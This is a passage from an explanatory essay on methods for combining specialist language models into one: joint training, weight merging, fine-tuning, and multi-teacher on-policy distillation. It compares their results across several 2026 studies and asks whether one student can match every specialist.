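The most direct method is to train one model on all the domains together. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) warns that joint reinforcement learning must reconcile competing updates. Developers can instead train on one domain after another, but then the result may depend on the order, because later training can undo what the model learned earlier.

Weight merging needs no further training. It adds each specialist's changes to the base model:

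merged model = base + c₁ × (specialist 1 − base) + c₂ × (specialist 2 − base) + …

This applies to every connection, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on set how much each specialist contributes. For example, suppose a connection has a strength of 5 in the base, 7 in the mathematics specialist and 4 in the coding specialist. Mathematics training raised the strength by 2 and coding training lowered it by 1, so coefficients of one half give 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5. The net increase of 0.5 is only a quarter of the change from mathematics training, and it is in the opposite direction to the change from coding training.

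The fourth method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), has spread quickly since early 2026. It trains a student model, usually another copy of the base, in four repeated steps:

1. The student receives a prompt from one domain and writes an answer.
2. The specialist for that domain processes the student's answer and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the specialist's.
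4. The updated student writes new answers to other prompts, with a different specialist for each domain.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers, whereas in off-policy distillation it learns from answers that the specialists wrote earlier. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, this could matter because a student that only imitates good answers gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes.

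Most versions of MOPD measure the difference between student and specialist with reverse KL divergence. At each position, this is the sum over all tokens of

student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ specialist's probability)

which is zero when the two agree completely. Forward KL divergence swaps the student and the specialist in the formula. Suppose the specialist gives two good continuations a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. Two imperfect students would then score as follows:

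| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

A lower KL is better, so reverse KL favours the student that has settled on one good continuation, while forward KL favours the student that covers both good continuations, even though it chooses the bad one a third of the time. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, argues that settling on the specialist's most confident choices reduces interference between domains. But settling in this way can't be essential to the method, because *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a version that uses forward KL.

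### Why a gain in one domain can cost another

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain may make another worse. According to the report, weight merging disrupts what each specialist has learned, and the drawback of off-policy training is that it uses answers unlike the student's own.

MOPD can have the same effect. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merged three 3-billion-parameter specialists into a model that averaged 31.5% on six benchmarks, about the same as plain MOPD (31.4%). Further training with the paper's own version of MOPD raised the merged model's average to 32.2%. All four scores in mathematics and instruction following rose, but both coding scores fell by about a point.

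One cause of the see-saw is that some domains influence training more than others. In *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the student's answers averaged 5,500 tokens in general reasoning and 1,100 in perception. If every token counts equally, a reasoning prompt has five times as much influence as a perception prompt. This is similar to the problem with the mathematics gradient that was ten times too large. *Branch and Consolidate* therefore gives each specialist equal weight, however long the answers are.

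Unequal influence doesn't explain every loss, though. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, coding had the largest average share of the training weight, at 40%, yet it was the only domain to get worse.

### When the specialists stay close to the base

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful comparison. It compares joint training, weight merging and MOPD with fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, but does not test training on one domain after another. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and specialists trained by reinforcement learning. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three agent tasks: household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and database queries.

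Their main measure is the share of the specialists' gains that the combined model recovers. If the base scores 40, the specialist 60 and the combined model 58, the combined model has recovered 90% of the gain. They also measured the average change on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. These are the averages over the eight pairings of a model and a set of specialists:

| Method | Gains recovered | Change on other tasks |
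|---|---|---|
| Joint reinforcement learning | 98.6% | −1.1 points |
| MOPD | 97.4% | −2.5 points |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 97.0% | −3.6 points |
| Weight merging | 92.3% | −2.7 points |

Fine-tuning did nearly as well as MOPD and took much less computation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, MOPD used 15 to 23 times as many processor hours as fine-tuning, not counting the one-time work of collecting the specialists' answers.

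Earlier studies found a larger advantage for on-policy training. Xie and colleagues repeated four of those comparisons, tuned both methods separately and kept only the specialists' successful answers for fine-tuning. The advantage shrank every time, in the largest case from 34 points to 3. Much of the reported benefit apparently came from comparing on-policy training with weak fine-tuning.

Joint training did best on both measures, which counts against the idea that developers have to train capabilities separately. In five of the eight pairings, it recovered more than 100% of the specialists' total gains. Developers do have practical reasons to prefer specialists, since separate teams can work in parallel, and changing the training for one domain might mean retuning the whole joint run. But these reasons concern how companies organise their work, so they give little support to the construction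 claim, that each capability needs its own part.

### Copying larger specialists

The choice of method matters more when the specialists are larger than the student. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on the three agent tasks, with specialists of two sizes:

| Size of specialists | Method | Gains recovered | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Fine-tuning | 98.3% | −5.4 points |
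| 1.7 billion | MOPD | 96.8% | −2.1 points |
| 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 99.3% | −14.8 points |
| 8 billion | MOPD | 73.3% | −3.3 points |

With the larger specialists, fine-tuning recovered almost all of the gains on agent tasks but badly hurt performance on other tasks. MOPD did much less harm to those other tasks but recovered much less of the gains. Neither method combined the specialists without loss, and the choice between them depends on how much the other tasks matter.

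These results don't show where the Pareto front is. A better method might recover 99% and lose only three points, in which case neither of these models would be on the front. Experiments like these can show that a combination is possible, but a failure may be due to the method rather than the capabilities.

### When the specialists have drifted apart

Liang and colleagues argue that most published comparisons use specialists that are unusually easy to combine, because reinforcement learning in one domain tends to keep a specialist close to its base. They started from a model with 35 billion parameters and gave each of six specialists large-scale fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which moved them further away. The simpler methods then did badly:

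| Method | Gains recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain MOPD | 30.0% |
| Best weight merge | 42.3% |
| Best earlier version of MOPD | 79.8% |
| Their full method | 97.0% |

Plain MOPD even left the student 3.6 points worse at agentic business tasks than it had been before.

The full method first merges the original student and all six specialists equally. It then applies MOPD to prompts that a specialist can solve and the student can't. During this stage, a frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to preserve existing abilities. A short final round focuses on any capability that still lags well behind.

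*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between specialists within one experiment. A 4-billion-parameter student learned from five specialists with plain MOPD. It recovered 96% of the gain in finance and 93% in instruction following, where the specialists were trained by reinforcement learning. The other three specialists were trained by fine-tuning, and from them the student recovered 25% of the gain in law, 4% in tool use and none in medicine. The two groups also cover different subjects, so the training method may not be the only cause.

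A specialist's distance from the student also seems to matter within the experiment by Liang and colleagues. They compared the student's 32 most likely tokens at each position with the specialist's. The overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception. After the main round of training, the student had recovered the smallest share of the gain in general reasoning and the largest in perception, and the other four capabilities fell in almost the same order as their overlaps. Six specialists are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a specialist's next-token probabilities may be a poor guide if it would never have begun an answer the way the student did.

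### What a shared base contributes

All these methods depend on the specialists sharing a base model. Weight merging only makes sense if a given connection does roughly the same job in each model, which is usually true of copies of one base. MOPD only requires the student and specialist to divide text into the same tokens, but it can also fail without a common base.

*MOPD* (2026), a study from Xiaomi, replaced the mathematics specialist with a larger, stronger model from the same Qwen3 family but with a different training history. The new teacher's answers were too unlike the student's, and training became unstable. In one version of the method, two of the student's five benchmark scores fell from 52 and 65 to below 1.

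This limits what successful combinations can show about general intelligence. They are evidence that one network can hold several capabilities, at least when the specialists were similar to begin with, but not that independently built systems are compatible.

### Does one student match every specialist?

A recovery rate is a compensatory measure, because a student can make up for falling short of one specialist by beating another. Lossless combination is a conjunctive standard. Liang and colleagues publish enough detail to compare the two:

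| Capability | Before combining | Specialist | After main round | After final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

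The student matched or beat three of the six specialists after the main round but beat only one after the final round, even though its overall recovery rose from 91% to 97%. The final round greatly improved general reasoning but slightly reduced three other scores, a small example of the see-saw effect.

Whether the final round was worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. The number of specialists matched fell from three to one, but the lowest recovery for any capability rose from 38% to 84%, so scoring by the minimum favours the final round even more strongly than scoring by the average. Neither version would pass a strict test of lossless combination. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, and a capability with a small gain, such as agentic business tasks, can have a misleading recovery percentage.

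Kim and colleagues' results also depend on how recovery is calculated. They improved on plain MOPD by pausing every 25 updates to add more of the weight changes from specialists whose domains were lagging. The 4-billion-parameter student then recovered an average of 87% of the gain in each domain. Adding up all the gains before dividing, as Liang and colleagues do, raises the figure to 95% for the same scores, because tool use had by far the largest gain and the student recovered all of it. The student matched one of its five specialists, and its lowest recovery was 63%, in medicine.

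Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, combined five specialists in image-based tasks. Merging them with equal weights, before any training, closed 74% of the gap between the base model's average score and the average score of the best specialist in each domain. Fifty updates of MOPD raised this to 91%. Again the student matched one of the five specialists. It fell short of the others by 1.4 to 1.9 points, more than the 0.7 points by which a domain score could vary between repeated tests.

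None of these three students matched every specialist, but most of the shortfalls are small compared with the original gains. For most practical purposes, a student within two points of each of five specialists is more useful than any one of them. The losses would matter more if the capabilities were steps in a long task, where small differences in reliability compound.

Larger models seem to lose less when capabilities are combined, as the Pareto front example suggested. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, weight merging recovered 99% of the gains in an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% in one with 1.7 billion. Kim and colleagues' method recovered 87% in their larger model and 76% in their smaller one. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

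### What developers leave out

At a larger scale, Xiaomi's *MOPD* reports that a student with 309 billion parameters matched or exceeded the relevant specialist on "most" benchmarks. This is encouraging, but lossless combination would require the student to do so on all of them.

Other companies provide less evidence. Upstage trained twelve specialists for Solar Open 2 and combined them with MOPD, and Kuaishou combined five for KAT-Coder-V2.5. Both compare the finished model with its rivals. A model can beat its rivals and still be much worse than its own specialists, so these comparisons can't show how much of the specialists' ability the finished model lost.

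Even a full comparison with the specialists would cover only the capabilities that the developer chose to train. Upstage's list includes mathematics, search, safety and abstention (declining to answer when unsure), but not long-term memory storage. A student can match all twelve specialists and still lack an ability that none of them had. It can also lose abilities that the base model had but no specialist covered. NVIDIA guards against this in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for prompts that no specialist covers.

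Developers also choose which tests to publish, and outsiders often can't repeat them. Liang and colleagues report unusually detailed results, but they evaluated four of their six capabilities only on internal benchmarks, so nobody else can check most of those results.

Tasks that need several capabilities at once are another gap. In MOPD, each prompt normally has one specialist as its teacher, so no teacher demonstrates how to combine two specialists' skills. The benchmarks are also mostly grouped by domain. In earlier experiments with nested functions, a model could learn every component and still fail to combine them. A student could therefore match every specialist in its own domain and still be no better than they are at tasks that cross domains.

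### Keeping the specialists separate

Developers could avoid these losses by keeping the specialists and adding a router, a program that chooses which specialist handles each request. If the router always chose correctly, every request within a single domain would go to the best available model.

The scores from Chang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good the router would have to be. With perfect routing, their five specialists would average 70.9, compared with 69.8 for the combined student. A specialist working outside its own domain averages about 60. If the router's mistakes were spread evenly, its accuracy would have to be at least

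(69.8 − 60.0) ÷ (70.9 − 60.0) ≈ 90%

for routing to beat the combined student. This should be achievable when the domains are as easy to tell apart as reading a chart and clicking a button on a screen. Some mistakes would be very costly, however. The specialist in science and mathematics scored only 16 on finding items on a screen, where the right specialist scored 80.

The main drawback is that someone has to store, run and update every specialist. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, so its twelve specialists have 3 trillion between them. Upstage could not fit them all on its processors during training and had to swap them in one at a time.

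Solar Open 2 also routes within a single network, using only 15 billion of its parameters for each token. The parts it chooses between are called experts, but they are not specialists in the sense used here, because developers train them together and don't normally assign each one a subject.

Routing is least suited to requests that need different abilities at different stages. An agent that starts by fixing a program may then have to search the web for documentation and write a report for a customer. The router could switch specialists at each stage, but each new specialist would have to understand what the previous one had done. Routing also doesn't help when a single step needs two specialists' abilities at once.

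The definition of general intelligence may not require the capabilities to be in one network. A router and its specialists could together pass every test on a list. This system would satisfy the conjunctive definition even if none of its parts were general, unless the list also included combining the capabilities.

### Convergence or imitation?

Many developers have adopted MOPD within a year. In January 2026, Xiaomi proposed the method under that name in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). By June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described training separate experts and combining them by on-policy distillation, and NVIDIA had added MOPD to its training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Upstage, Kuaishou and others followed. This could look like the convergence that the conjunctive argument predicts.

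But the laboratories were not working independently, and their methods are similar largely because they drew on shared earlier work. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* both cite the same 2025 on-policy distillation work from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* names the methods of DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi as its predecessors.

The laboratories have also modified the method they copied. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities for every possible token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version that uses seven specialists and compares probabilities only for the token the student chose. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that Xiaomi's later model MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the final result so that the student can surpass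 its specialists. Upstage left out such a reward because it wanted the student only to match its specialists.

Alternatives to MOPD also work, which suggests that the demands allow more than one solution. Xie and colleagues found that joint training and well-tuned fine-tuning worked about as well as MOPD when the specialists were close to their base. They also note that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash combine specialists by fine-tuning. NVIDIA itself left the MOPD stage out of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The spread of MOPD is therefore better explained by companies imitating a published method that suits those with many separate teams than by a lack of other solutions.

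Even when laboratories copy one another, they probably wouldn't keep using such an expensive method if it gave poor results. Its popularity is therefore some evidence that it works, particularly for specialists that have diverged. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting models are alike. Even in the controlled experiments of Xie and colleagues, models with nearly the same scores behaved differently. On the three agent tasks, weight merging made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers 23% longer than the base model's, while the distillation methods made them 22% to 67% longer.
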